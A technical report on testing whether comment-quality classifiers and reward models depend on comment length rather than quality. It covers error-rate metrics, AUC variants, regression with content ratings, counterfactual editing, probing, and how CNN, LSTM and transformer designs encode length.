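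Comparing the lengths of errors and correct decisions within the same class also helps. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) does this for a detector of machine-written text. The machine-written texts that the detector missed averaged 177 words, compared with 243 for those it caught. The human texts it wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it cleared. Both kinds of error involved shorter texts, which suggests that short texts gave the detector too little information. When a model treats length as a sign of quality, its false negatives are also shorter than its correct positives, but its false positives are longer than its correct negatives. For the best classifier in the example, false negatives averaged 47 words against 90 for correct positives, and false positives averaged 73 against 30 for correct negatives. Kolhatkar and colleagues' table doesn't allow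 this comparison because it gives no lengths for correctly classified comments.

To sum up the differences between bins in one number, a developer can borrow a measure from research on bias. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a toxicity model that gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They grouped comments by the identity term they contained and added up how far each group's error rate was from the overall one. With length bins *b* instead of identity terms, the formula for false positives is:

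$$\text{False positive equality difference} = \sum_{b} \left|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_b\right|$$

FPR is the false positive rate, the share of all poor comments that the model accepts, and FPR with the subscript *b* is the same share within one bin. The formula for false negatives has the same form. A length-blind classifier has an equality difference of 0. The best classifier in the example has an overall FPR of 14%, so its equality difference is |0.14 − 0.06| + |0.14 − 0.46| = 0.40, compared with 1.00 for the length-only rule.

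The sum tends to grow with the number of bins, so a result for five bins is not comparable with one for ten. Dividing by the number of bins gives an average that is easier to compare. Dixon and colleagues report a total of 74.13 for their original model across 51 identity terms. Each term can add at most 1, so this total presumably covers several of the ten copies of the model they trained.

The result also depends on the cut-off. Dixon and colleagues used the one at which false positives and false negatives are equally common. A site that promotes only its best comments would set a stricter one, such as a 90% chance that a comment is constructive. In the example, long comments whose text looks constructive have a 97% chance, so they pass. Short comments with equally good text have only a 69% chance, so the site never promotes a short comment. The equality difference for false positives falls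 from 0.40 to 0.06, because the site now accepts very few poor comments of any length. But the difference for false negatives rises from 0.40 to 0.54. A developer who checked only the false positives would think the problem had almost disappeared.

Many sites sort comments by score, without a cut-off. For this situation, Dixon and colleagues proposed pinned AUC, which is the AUC calculated on a mixture of one group's comments and a sample of all comments. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) found that it doesn't work when the share of each class differs between groups. This is true of the length bins in the example, where 80% of the long comments are constructive but only 20% of the short ones are. This report recommends the measures in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), which also need no cut-off and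 can handle unequal shares.

A related approach is to compare pairs of comments. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studies models that choose the better of two answers. It measures length bias as a model's accuracy when the longer answer is better minus its accuracy when the shorter one is. If the best classifier in the example ranks comments by their chance of being constructive, it puts a long constructive comment above a short poor one 99.6% of the time, but a short constructive comment above a long poor one only 29% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. Its length bias is therefore 0.70.

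This does not show up in the overall AUC, which is 0.92 because only 4% of all pairs of a constructive and a poor comment combine a short constructive comment with a long poor one. Ignoring length would raise the success rate on those pairs from 29% to 84% but lower the overall AUC to 0.84.

### Why a good model can have uneven error rates

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains why unequal error rates are weak evidence of a faulty model. Its main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. When groups differ like this, a model that estimates each person's risk correctly and applies the same cut-off to everyone will usually have different error rates for each group. The error rates then reflect how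 risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions.

Length bins differ much more than these two groups do. Forcing error rates to be equal across lengths would also make a classifier much less accurate. In the example, the best classifier is right 86% of the time, but one with equal error rates at both lengths can be right at most 74% of the time.

When applied to comments, this defence of unequal error rates depends on the labels being correct and on commenters not padding what they write. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves warn that biased labels distort risk estimates. If crowd workers labelled long comments constructive when they were unsure, a model that predicts their labels accurately will favour long comments too. And once commenters pad, long comments are no longer constructive 80% of the time, so using length makes the classifier less accurate. A site may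 therefore reasonably accept lower accuracy on old comments in return for more equal error rates.

Error rates can also vary with length because a short text contains less evidence. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) works this out for detectors of machine-written text that average a score over the words. Averages over fewer words vary more by chance. If human texts have the same average score *μ* at every length, the false positive rate at a length of *n* is

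$$\alpha(n) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\tau - \mu)\sqrt{\rho n}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where *τ* is the cut-off, *σ* measures how much the score varies from word to word, *ρ* scales the length to allow for words that are not independent evidence, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. Suppose that the cut-off is two standard deviations above the average for 100-word texts, so that the detector wrongly flags 2.3% of them. For 25-word texts the spread is twice as large and the cut-off is only one standard deviation above the average, so the detector wrongly flags 16%. It treats every word alike and doesn't use length as evidence. The average score can itself change with length, though. For the score studied in the paper, a cut-off chosen for long texts was cautious on short ones, and the cost was that the detector missed more machine-written texts.

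### Comparing a model with a single rater

People's error rates also vary between kinds of comments, so a model's variation should be compared with theirs rather than with zero. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) makes this comparison for language models that label toxicity. It draws one of a comment's raters at random, treats the majority of the other raters as correct, and counts that rater's errors in the same way as the model's. Among news comments that most raters called non-toxic, the single rater's false positive rate rose from 5.9% for comments without the word "you" to 10.0% for those with four or more second-person words. Claude Haiku's rate rose from 12.1% to 50.9%. The rise also appeared within each of five bands of comment length, so it was not a side effect of longer comments containing more second-person words.

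The same comparison would work with length in place of the word "you". Several workers judged each comment in the Constructive Comments Corpus, so one worker's judgments could be compared with the models'. If that worker missed short constructive comments much less often than BERT did, that would be better evidence than BERT's error rates alone that the model relies too much on length. The comparison wouldn't detect a habit that all the workers shared, because the majority's judgments would reflect it too.

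Yue also proves a formula that separates the effects of different errors. Adapted to length, it concerns the gap between the share of long comments and the share of short comments that count as constructive. According to the raters in the invented example, this gap is 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points. For a classifier, the formula is

$$\text{classifier's gap} - \text{raters' gap} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} - 1) \times \text{raters' gap} + S_{FP} + S_{TP}$$

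TPR is the classifier's recall. The first term is the effect of errors that are equally common at all lengths, and the two *S* terms are the effects of false and true positives becoming more or less common as length increases. For the length-blind classifier, the first term is −12 points and both *S* terms are zero, so its gap is 48 points. For the best classifier, the three terms are about −17, +13 and +13, so its gap is 69.

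Random errors therefore weaken the relation between score and length, while relying on length strengthens it. These two effects could cancel out, leaving a classifier with the same 60-point gap as the raters. A model may therefore be using length even if its scores follow length exactly as closely as the labels do.

### How many errors the averages rest on

Kolhatkar and colleagues' averages come from a small number of comments. If the test set has the same mix as the whole corpus, about 1,300 of its 2,400 comments are constructive. If the model also labels the same number of comments constructive as the raters did, an F1 of 0.93 means about 90 false negatives and 90 false positives. For the feature model, an F1 of 0.91 means nearly 120 of each.

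The study doesn't report how much the lengths of these comments vary. Suppose they typically differ from their average by 30 words. Chance alone would then typically shift an average over 90 comments by about 3 words, the gap between two such averages by 4 or 5, and the difference between two models' gaps by about 6. The CNN's gap of 10 words and BERT's gap of 12 are therefore too close to tell apart. The 14-word difference between the gaps of the CNN and the biLSTM is more likely to be real, and the two models' correlations, 0.32 and 0.76, support this. Training the same network again can also change the results, which is why Dixon and colleagues trained each of their models ten times, but Kolhatkar and colleagues give only one figure for each model.

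Dividing the errors into bins leaves even fewer in each. Five bins of equal size would each contain about 18 false positives. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, the group of the longest Nigerian texts contains only 17 texts. One model's error rate there was 15.8 percentage points below its overall rate, a difference of about three texts.

Small bins make the equality difference less precise and also bias it upwards. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) proves this for several measures of how much error rates differ between groups, including the average absolute difference. Chance moves some groups' rates up and others down, but the equality difference uses the absolute values of these deviations, so they add up instead of cancelling out. If a model accepts 8% of poor comments at every length, its true equality difference is 0. When it is tested on 1,100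 poor comments, however, the expected measurement is about 0.07 with five equal bins and about 0.20 with ten. Using more bins can therefore create the appearance of length dependence.

Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance of error rates between groups, because the part due to chance can be estimated and subtracted. They also show that estimating uncertainty in the usual way, by recalculating the measure on many random resamples of the data, adds more noise that needs its own correction. In their test on census income data, the standard measures showed significant differences between groups, but these were no longer significant after the correction.

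### What equal error rates would prove

Even a large test set with equal error rates in every bin wouldn't prove that a model ignores length. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define ignoring a feature by what happens when only that feature changes. If X(z) is the comment as it would have been written with length z, the model f ignores length when

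$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for any two lengths z and z′. An ordinary dataset contains each comment at only one length, so nobody can check this directly. Veitch and colleagues instead work out what the scores of such a model must look like in ordinary data, and the answer depends on what causes what.

If the label stands for something that existed before the text, such as the writer having a good reason to give, a classifier that doesn't depend on length must produce scores unrelated to length within each class. Its error rates are then equal in all length bins. If the label is only the raters' reaction to the finished text, and some outside factor links length and label, the scores must be unrelated to length across all comments. A simple correlation between score and length would then be evidence of dependence. Mixing Picks and Yahoo comments may create this second kind of link. The Constructive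 Comments Corpus seems closer to the first case, since people with more to contribute write more. Veitch and colleagues warn that training a model to meet the wrong condition can discard useful information without removing the model's dependence on the feature.

Either condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose a classifier in the invented example follows clear text, but prefers long comments when an ambiguous comment is about politics and short ones when it is about sport. If half the comments at each length and in each class are about each topic, the two preferences cancel out. The classifier misses 26% of constructive comments at both lengths, the same as one that guesses on ambiguous comments. Yet its classification of every ambiguous comment, 40% of the total, depends on length, and anyone writing about politics can benefit from padding. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*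 (Fawkes, 2023) proves that passing a test of this kind doesn't limit how often or how strongly a model's output changes when the feature does. To measure those changes, a developer has to change the length of individual comments and score them again.

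## Which other tests separate length from quality?

Writing and checking edited comments takes work, so an auditor would normally start with tests that use existing comments. Many of the newest methods come from research on reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training, and on language models used as judges to pick the better of two answers. These models assess the quality of text, as comment-quality classifiers do, so the same tests can be used on comments, although the results may differ.

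### Holding length constant

The most direct way to take length out of a test is to collect texts of similar length. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) asked debaters and members of the public to submit arguments through a form that accepted only arguments of 8 to 36 words. Crowd workers then compared pairs of arguments for the same side whose lengths differed by no more than 20%.

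A length-only baseline chose the better argument in 55% of these pairs, compared with 76% on an older dataset from debate websites. BERT reached 80% on the new pairs and 83% on the old ones, so its lead over the baseline was 25 percentage points on the new pairs and 7 on the old ones.

The 36-word limit leaves room for only a sentence or two. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, object that it prevents deeper reasoning, and Toledo and colleagues concede that a system trained on such data may not handle long arguments correctly. Also, a classifier that does well on comments of equal length has learned something besides length, but it may still use length when comments vary in length.

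Matching texts by length after collection avoids the cap. In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) had nine language models choose the stronger of two arguments and explain the choice. Crowd workers then compared how persuasive the explanations were. The more persuasive explanations were more likely to criticise the rejected argument (contrast) and to add new information (novelty). When the researchers kept only explanations within 20% of each other in length, the difference in contrast remained significant but the difference in novelty did not.

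Novelty may have seemed important only because longer explanations contain more of it. But new information takes words to express, so matching on length may also have removed part of a real advantage. Matching also discarded some of the study's 270 explanations, which may have left too few to detect an effect. An auditor who runs the same comparison with a classifier's scores would face the same uncertainty about any feature that loses its effect.

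Stricter matching discards more data. *reWordBench* (2025) compared answers chosen with the help of two reward models, and keeping only pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens (words or parts of words) left 100 to 250 pairs. Answers chosen with the improved model won 58%, 57% and 52% of the comparisons in three settings. Even with 250 pairs, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so the 52% could easily be due to chance.

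Conversely, an auditor can hold the human rating constant while length varies. *AudioJudge* (2025) examined pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as equally good, and every model tested tended to pick the longer one. The models' overall ranking of the competing systems still agreed closely with the human ranking, partly because tied pairs made up only about 20% of the data. On a comment page, though, much of the order depends on comparisons between comments of similar quality.

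Two comments with the same rating can still differ a little in quality, because raters have only a few grades to choose from and make mistakes. If longer comments are usually better, the longer of two tied comments will also be slightly better on average, so a classifier may be right to score it somewhat higher.

### Comparing scores across lengths

Evaluating a classifier within length bins keeps more of the data, but it can miss a bias that appears only when comments from different bins compete. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* provides three measures that separate the two situations. They compare one group, the subgroup, with all other comments, the background. For the constructiveness of long comments, they are:

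- Subgroup AUC is the probability that a constructive long comment scores higher than a poor long one.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") is the probability that a constructive comment from another bin scores higher than a poor long one. A low value means that poor long comments are likely to become false positives.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") is the probability that a constructive long comment scores higher than a poor one from another bin. A low value means that constructive long comments are likely to become false negatives.

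Eight comments are enough to show how far apart these measures can be:

| | Scores of constructive comments | Scores of poor comments |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.60, 0.45 |
| Short | 0.50, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.10 |

In each length bin, every constructive comment scores higher than every poor one, so the subgroup AUC is 1 for both bins. The BNSP AUC for long comments is also 1. But the classifier correctly orders only one of the four pairs of a short constructive comment and a long poor one (0.50 against 0.45), so the BPSN AUC is 0.25. The overall AUC is 13/16, or 0.81, which doesn't show that the errors are all in these pairs.

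Real models show this pattern with other features. On simple test sentences containing the word "homosexual", an early version of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It could separate toxic from harmless sentences containing the word, but it often scored the harmless ones above toxic sentences about other groups. A later version raised the BPSN AUC to 0.91.

A shift in scores can matter even when it puts no poor comment above a constructive one. Suppose all long constructive comments score 0.9, all short constructive ones 0.8 and all poor ones below 0.3. The three AUCs are 1, but a page sorted by score shows every long constructive comment before any short one. The positive average equality gap detects this:

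$$\text{Positive AEG} = \frac{1}{2} - P(\text{background score} > \text{subgroup score})$$

The comparison uses only constructive comments, one from each group. The gap is 0 if neither group tends to score higher, and here it is 0.5, its maximum. A second version compares poor comments in the same way.

None of these measures shows whether the model relies too much on length, because even the best possible classifier in the earlier invented example ranks comments well within each length and badly across lengths. Long constructive comments may also be better than short constructive ones, which would justify part of the equality gap. A plot of the average score in each bin, such as the one in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), has the same weakness.

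### Regression with ratings of content

A regression can account for quality without discarding unmatched comments. It needs a human rating of each comment's content as well as its length:

$$\text{score} = a + b \log_2(\text{words}) + c \times \text{content rating} + \text{error}$$

The coefficient *b* is the average change in score when length doubles and the content rating stays the same. If *b* is 0.05, a 200-word comment scores 0.10 higher on average than a 50-word comment with the same rating, because 50 doubled twice is 200. The logarithm makes the step from 20 to 40 words count as much as the step from 200 to 400.

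For a model that chooses between two texts, the outcome is the probability *P* of choosing the first. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) uses this form to check whether length explains its findings on social bias:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{difference in length}$$

Here β₀ is the model's preference between two texts of equal length. A value of 0.4 means that the model chooses the first kind of text 60% of the time. Someone auditing the effect of length would look at β₁ instead and add the difference in content ratings to the equation. The difference in length has to vary across pairs. In one of the paper's tests, swapping a pronoun always changes the length by the same amount, so the regression cannot separate the effect of length from that of the swap.

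Unreliable ratings are a bigger problem, because they can make a model that ignores length look dependent on it. Take a perfect classifier whose score equals the true quality of a comment, and measure all quantities in standard deviations. Let *r* be the correlation between quality and log length, and *λ* the share of the variation in ratings that reflects true quality, with the rest being random error. The regression then gives

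$$b = \frac{r(1-\lambda)}{1-\lambda r^2}$$

With perfect ratings, *λ* is 1 and *b* is 0, as it should be. Toledo and colleagues provide a realistic value of *λ* for imperfect ratings. They split the raters of 1,154 arguments into two groups, with at least seven raters per argument in each, and the two groups' scores had a correlation of 0.53. That correlation estimates *λ* for one group's scores. Averaging the scores of both groups would raise *λ* to about 0.69.

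If *r* is 0.6, the perfect classifier gets a coefficient of 0.60 without the ratings, 0.35 with the ratings of one group, and 0.25 with those of both. Seven raters per argument would therefore remove less than half of the false effect. Ratings of comments may be more reliable, since comments differ more in quality than these short arguments do, but an auditor needs to measure *λ* before interpreting *b*.

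If raters favour long comments, controlling for their ratings hides the same bias in the classifier. This error would be less likely if raters listed the separate reasons, facts and experiences in each comment instead of giving it an overall grade.

Comparing average scores without any ratings is even less reliable. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive. The researchers built several sets of 9,374 reviews, with long reviews more likely to be positive in each successive set. The difference between the classifier's average scores for long and short reviews grew, even though the classifier stayed the same. When the researchers instead changed the length of individual reviews, they found an effect close to zero.

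### Editing comments

An auditor can change a comment's length in several ways while trying to keep its content the same:

| Version | Text | Words | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The city should keep the night bus, because hospital staff finish after the last train. | 15 | |
| Repeated | The same sentence twice | 30 | The model may penalise repetition but still reward varied filler |
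| Padded | The original, followed by "I have been following this topic for a while and wanted to share my view." | 30 | The new sentence may make the writer sound better informed |
| Condensed | Keep the night bus: hospital staff finish after the last train. | 11 | The edit may lose a point or change the tone |

Doubling the length of comments that start at 20, 50 and 150 words shows whether the effect of length levels off. Editing in both directions is also useful. Reber and colleagues point out that adding a property to texts without it can have a substantially different effect from removing it from texts that have it. For example, padding a short comment may raise its score, while condensing a long one may barely change it.

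People need to confirm that an edit left the quality unchanged. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) includes a short answer listing three benefits of exercise: better cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and less stress. The supposedly padded version also recommends at least 30 minutes of aerobic exercise a day and mentions cortisol, a stress hormone. A model that prefers the longer version may be responding to the extra facts.

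Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 pairs and took the majority's choice. They then calculated how often the models preferred the longer version (skew) and how often they disagreed with the majority (miscalibration). The skew was 60.1%, which means little without knowing how often people preferred the longer version too. Even if a model and the human majority each prefer the longer version in 60 of 100 pairs, they can disagree on as many as 80 of them.

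A model can also pass a padding test because it is largely insensitive to content. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) guards against this with two sets of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other and about 2.8 times as long, so the right verdict was a tie. In another 25, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, so the longer one should have won.

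For the padded pairs, Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. The result was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. All five models chose the complete answer in at least 88% of the cut-off pairs. So models that reward padding can also recognise missing content, although a text that stops abruptly is easy to spot.

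Fifty pairs are too few to detect the smaller differences. If a model produces few ties, chance can move its result by about 0.28 in either direction, so only the first two values would be clearly different from zero.

Content is easier to check when the answers are mathematical. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave reward models a wrong answer and a correct answer to the same school maths problem. The correct answer was either concise or verbose. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the wrong ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477. A model that judges correctness should prefer the correct answer equally often whether it is concise or verbose.

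An older reward model usually chose the correct answer when it was verbose but did no better than chance when it was concise. Several newer models had the opposite bias, being more likely to reject a correct answer when it was verbose. Fein and colleagues note that these newer models were trained on data selected to remove the preference for long answers. A test for length dependence therefore has to check whether a model penalizes length as well as whether it rewards it.

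### When a language model does the editing

Rewriting hundreds of comments by hand is slow, but a language model asked to change only the length will often change other things too. Reber and colleagues tested this problem using whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to change only the opening. It also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if starting with a vowel had lowered it by 2 points.

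Their solution is to rewrite the text twice and compare the two rewrites with each other. For a long comment *x* and a classifier *f*, the estimated effect of length is

$$f(\text{long}(\text{short}(x))) - f(\text{short}(x))$$

The language model first shortens the comment and then lengthens the result. Because it has rewritten both versions, corrected typos and a more polished style raise both scores and cancel out. In the review with the typos, the second rewrite restored the opening vowel and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct.

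The method assumes that a rewrite's side effects are the same in both directions and that they add to the score separately from the property being tested. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a language model may invent an example when it lengthens a comment and drop one when it shortens a comment. People still have to check the pairs. A same-length rewrite is a useful control because it shows how much scores change when only the wording does.

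Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length on several reward models with this method than by comparing the average scores of long and short texts. They suggest that the simpler comparison may produce most of the length bias reported for reward models. Soumik's results for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that some judges do have the bias. The two studies tested different models and different kinds of edit, so an auditor can't assume that either result holds for a comment-quality classifier.

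### Looking inside the model

A probe is a simple tool for reading a property, such as length, from the numbers a neural network computes while processing a text. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it for the score. Suppose a network represents a comment by two numbers, 2 for its reasons and 5 for its length, and multiplies them by weights of 1 and 0. The score is 2 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 2. A probe can read the length perfectly, but setting the length to zero leaves the score at 2, because the network doesn't use it. If the weights were 0.8 and 0.1, the score would be 2.1, and setting the length to zero would lower it to 1.6, so that network does use length.

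Fein and colleagues carried out this kind of removal on real reward models. They averaged the internal numbers for verbose correct answers, subtracted the average for concise correct answers to the same questions, and scaled the difference to a length of 1. The result is a direction *p* in the space of internal numbers. They then removed the part of each text's representation *h* that lay along this direction:

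$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

The gap between verbose and concise answers shrank, which is evidence that the models had used the information along that direction. If verbose answers also explain their steps better, though, removing the direction deletes some information about explanations too. Fein and colleagues therefore checked the altered models on a general test of reward models and found no significant loss of accuracy. If removing a direction doesn't shrink the gap, the model may still use length, because it could encode length in a more complicated way than a single direction.

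Deleting the length features and retraining is a weaker test, because some of the remaining features can stand in for length. Wachsmuth and Werner predicted experts' ratings of overall argument quality on a scale from 1 to 3. Length features alone gave an average error of 0.36, lower than any other group of features. All the features together gave 0.37 with or without the length features, which makes length seem unnecessary.

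Word attributions divide a model's score among the words of a comment, which can hide its dependence on length. If a classifier adds 0.004 for every word and another 0.05 for the word "because", length contributes 0.40 to the score of a 100-word comment. But "because" has the highest attribution, and every other word looks negligible. Adding up the attributions of common words such as "the" and "of" would reveal this dependence if the total keeps rising with comment length.

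An attribution method can also treat length as a separate feature. Elaraby and colleagues trained a separate model to predict persuasiveness from contrast, length and novelty, then used an attribution method called SHAP to rank the three features. Length came second, behind contrast. The ranking reflects how much each feature contributed to that model's predictions, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone lengthened an explanation.

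### A compact audit protocol

The following plan starts with the easiest tests and bases the verdict on edited comments. It assumes scores from 0 to 1. The thresholds are judgement calls, and a site could choose others depending on how far a given change in score moves a comment up the page.

| Step | Material | Result that points to length dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare within and across bins | 1,000 comments in five length bins, with 100 constructive and 100 poor ones in each | Subgroup AUCs are high, but a cross-bin AUC is at least 0.10 lower |
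| 2. Run the regression | The same comments, with content ratings from at least seven people each | With all quantities in standard deviations, *b* is clearly above the value that rating errors alone would produce, or clearly below zero |
| 3. Edit comments | 400 comments, 100 from each combination of short or long and constructive or poor | Doubling the length changes the average score by more than 0.05 in either direction |
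| 4. Look inside, if possible | The edited pairs from step 3, with separate pairs for finding the length direction | Removing the direction shrinks the effect found in step 3 without lowering accuracy at equal length |

Step 1 requires the auditor to search for short constructive comments and long poor ones, because a random sample contains few of either. With 100 comments of each class, an AUC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about 0.06.

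In step 3, each comment needs a padded version, a condensed version, a rewrite of the same length and a version with one real reason added. Three people compare each version with the original, and the auditor replaces any padded, condensed or same-length version that the majority finds better or worse. For 400 comments, this takes at least 4,800 judgements, or about $4,800 at the dollar per judgement that Bharadwaj and colleagues paid. The auditor then subtracts the average effect of the same-length rewrites from the effect of changing the length. If the corrected effects typically vary by 0.1 between comments, their average over 400 comments is uncertain by about 0.01. For models that choose between two texts, Soumik estimates that 400 comparisons can reliably detect a difference no smaller than 4 to 5 percentage points.

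The auditor should set the decision rule before scoring anything. If the whole 95% confidence interval for the corrected effect lies above 0.05 or below −0.05, the classifier depends on length. If the whole interval lies between those values, any average dependence is too small to matter by this standard. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive and the test needs more comments. Because opposite effects can cancel in an average, the auditor should also count how many individual scores move by more than 0.10 and compare that with the count for same-length rewrites. Finally, the auditor should check that adding a real reason raises the score, because a classifier that gives every comment the same score would pass all the other parts of step 3.

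If the first two steps suggest length dependence but the third finds none, the classifier probably responds to something that tends to come with length in real comments, such as the number of reasons given. Padding of the kind tested would not raise its scores.

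## Why does model design change the dependence on length?

Most comment-quality classifiers end with a formula that takes a fixed number of inputs, so they have to convert a comment of any length into a fixed-size list of numbers. The conversion method determines how that list changes when someone adds words to the comment.

### From a comment to a fixed list of numbers

The simplest list gives the number of times each word in the vocabulary occurs in the comment. Like the other raw counts, these double when someone pastes the comment twice, and they add up to its length in words.

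Dividing each count by the number of words removes this effect, but padding then dilutes the evidence. If "because" is one word of a ten-word comment, adding ten words of filler lowers its share from 10% to 5%. Averaging a comment's word vectors dilutes the evidence in the same way.

Even an average contains information about length. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained a probe to sort Wikipedia sentences into eight length bands using only their averaged word vectors. It was right 45% to 65% of the time, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common band. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly, so the probe wasn't just recognising words typical of long sentences. The main reason is probably that word vectors point in different directions and partly cancel out.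 For *n* unrelated vectors of typical size *s*, centred on zero, the size of the average is roughly

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If word vectors were unrelated, going from 20 to 100 words would shrink the norm of their average by about 55%. Real word vectors are related, and Adi and colleagues found that the shrinkage levels off in longer sentences.

A recurrent network, such as the biLSTM, processes one word at a time and updates the same list of numbers after each. Because it updates once per word, it can learn to keep a running count. Baillargeon, Cossette and Lamontagne trained an LSTM, the one-directional version of the biLSTM, on two classes of random number sequences that differed only in length (*Preventing RNN from Using Sequence Length as a Feature*, 2022). When the classes had average lengths of 10 and 11, the network did no better than guessing. It was right 71% of the time for averages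 of 10 and 13, and 95% of the time for 10 and 20.

The researchers also trained an LSTM on Amazon reviews after removing the short negative ones and the long positive ones. It correctly classified every long negative and short positive review in the test set, but only 7.0% of the short negative and long positive ones. The researchers then shortened the long positive reviews and duplicated the text of the short negative ones. Accuracy on these reviews rose to 90.4%, although the changes had added no new content, so length had decided most of the predictions. Training with weight decay, which penalises large internal weights, raised accuracy on the unaltered reviews from 7.0% to 63.9%. An LSTM trained on all the reviews reached 94.1% on the same test.

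A convolutional network (CNN) slides filters along the text. Each filter scores how well every run of a few neighbouring words matches a pattern learned in training. The CNN of Kolhatkar and colleagues has 384 filters, 128 each for runs of three, four and five words. Max-pooling then keeps only the highest score from each filter, so a comment of any length produces 384 numbers. If a filter's scores along a comment are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, the output is 0.9, and a second score of 0.9 would not change it.

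A transformer, such as BERT, splits the comment into tokens and repeatedly updates the numbers for each token using a weighted average of the numbers for all tokens, an operation called attention. The weights add up to 1, so in a longer comment more tokens share the same total. The final decision uses either the numbers for one special token or the average across all tokens. BERT also receives each token's position, which could provide further information about length. It processes at most 512 tokens, so any text after that has no effect.

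| Design | Same comment pasted twice | New filler added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | All counts double | Counts of the filler words rise |
| Shares and averages | No change | The original words count for less |
| Recurrent network | The result can change with every word | The result can change with every word |
| CNN with max-pooling | Almost no change | Each filter's response stays the same or rises |
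| Transformer | Usually a small change, up to the cut-off | Attention is available to more tokens, up to the cut-off |

### Are convolutional networks resistant to length?

Kolhatkar and colleagues argue that max-pooling gives CNNs an "inbuilt resistance to overfitting to length". But Dixon and colleagues had earlier written that "our CNN models are sensitive to length". The two papers share three authors, Dixon, Sorensen and Thain.

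The earlier remark is weak evidence on its own. Dixon and colleagues made it to explain why they balanced their training data by length, and they don't report how sensitive the models were to length. They refer readers to their code for the details of the network, so their network may have pooled differently. They were also scoring toxicity, and a CNN could depend on length for one task and not for another. That would still weaken the argument from design, because a protection built into max-pooling should work for both tasks.

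Max-pooling does stop a network from adding up matches. However, a longer comment gives each filter more chances to find a strong match. If filter *k* has the response *r* at each of *n* positions, its output is

$$m_k = \max\big(r_k(1), r_k(2), \ldots, r_k(n)\big)$$

Adding text at the end keeps these responses unchanged and adds new ones, so the maximum can only stay the same or rise.

Suppose a filter responds strongly by chance at 1% of positions, independently of one another. The probability of at least one strong response is

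$$1 - 0.99^n$$

The chance that a filter responds is 18% for a text with 20 positions and 63% for one with 100. If all 384 filters behaved this way independently, about 70 would respond to the shorter text and about 243 to the longer one. The final layer could then distinguish the two lengths almost perfectly by adding up the responses. Real filters overlap and respond to varying degrees, so the separation would be less sharp.

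The effect also levels off. At 500 positions the probability is 99%, so more text can hardly raise it. A rarer filter that responds at 0.1% of positions still carries information about the length of longer comments. Its probability is 2% for 20 positions, 10% for 100 and 39% for 500.

The final layer multiplies each filter's output by a positive or negative weight, so a filter can raise or lower the score. A filter that matches "the reason is" might have a positive weight, and one that matches an insult a negative weight. If the filters that respond by chance have evenly balanced weights, their effects roughly cancel out. But if most long comments in the training data are constructive, giving positive weights to filters that match ordinary phrases will reduce the training error.

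Even small weights can make length affect the score substantially. If every filter in the example has a weight of 0.01 and a strong response counts as 1, the 173 extra responses add 1.73 to the raw score. With the usual conversion from raw scores to probabilities, this can move a comment from about 30% to 70%. In a toxicity model trained on data where short comments are more often toxic, the weights would tend to be negative, so padding would lower the toxicity score.

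Experiments confirm that max-pooling can preserve length. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, trained probes to sort sentences of 5 to 28 words into six length bands. Always choosing the same band would be right 20% of the time. The probe was right 90.3% of the time when it used the output of an untrained, max-pooled CNN. With an untrained biLSTM, it was right 73.3% of the time using max-pooling and only 36.7% using the network's final state. After the biLSTM was trained on translation, the probe was right about 80% of the time with either version.

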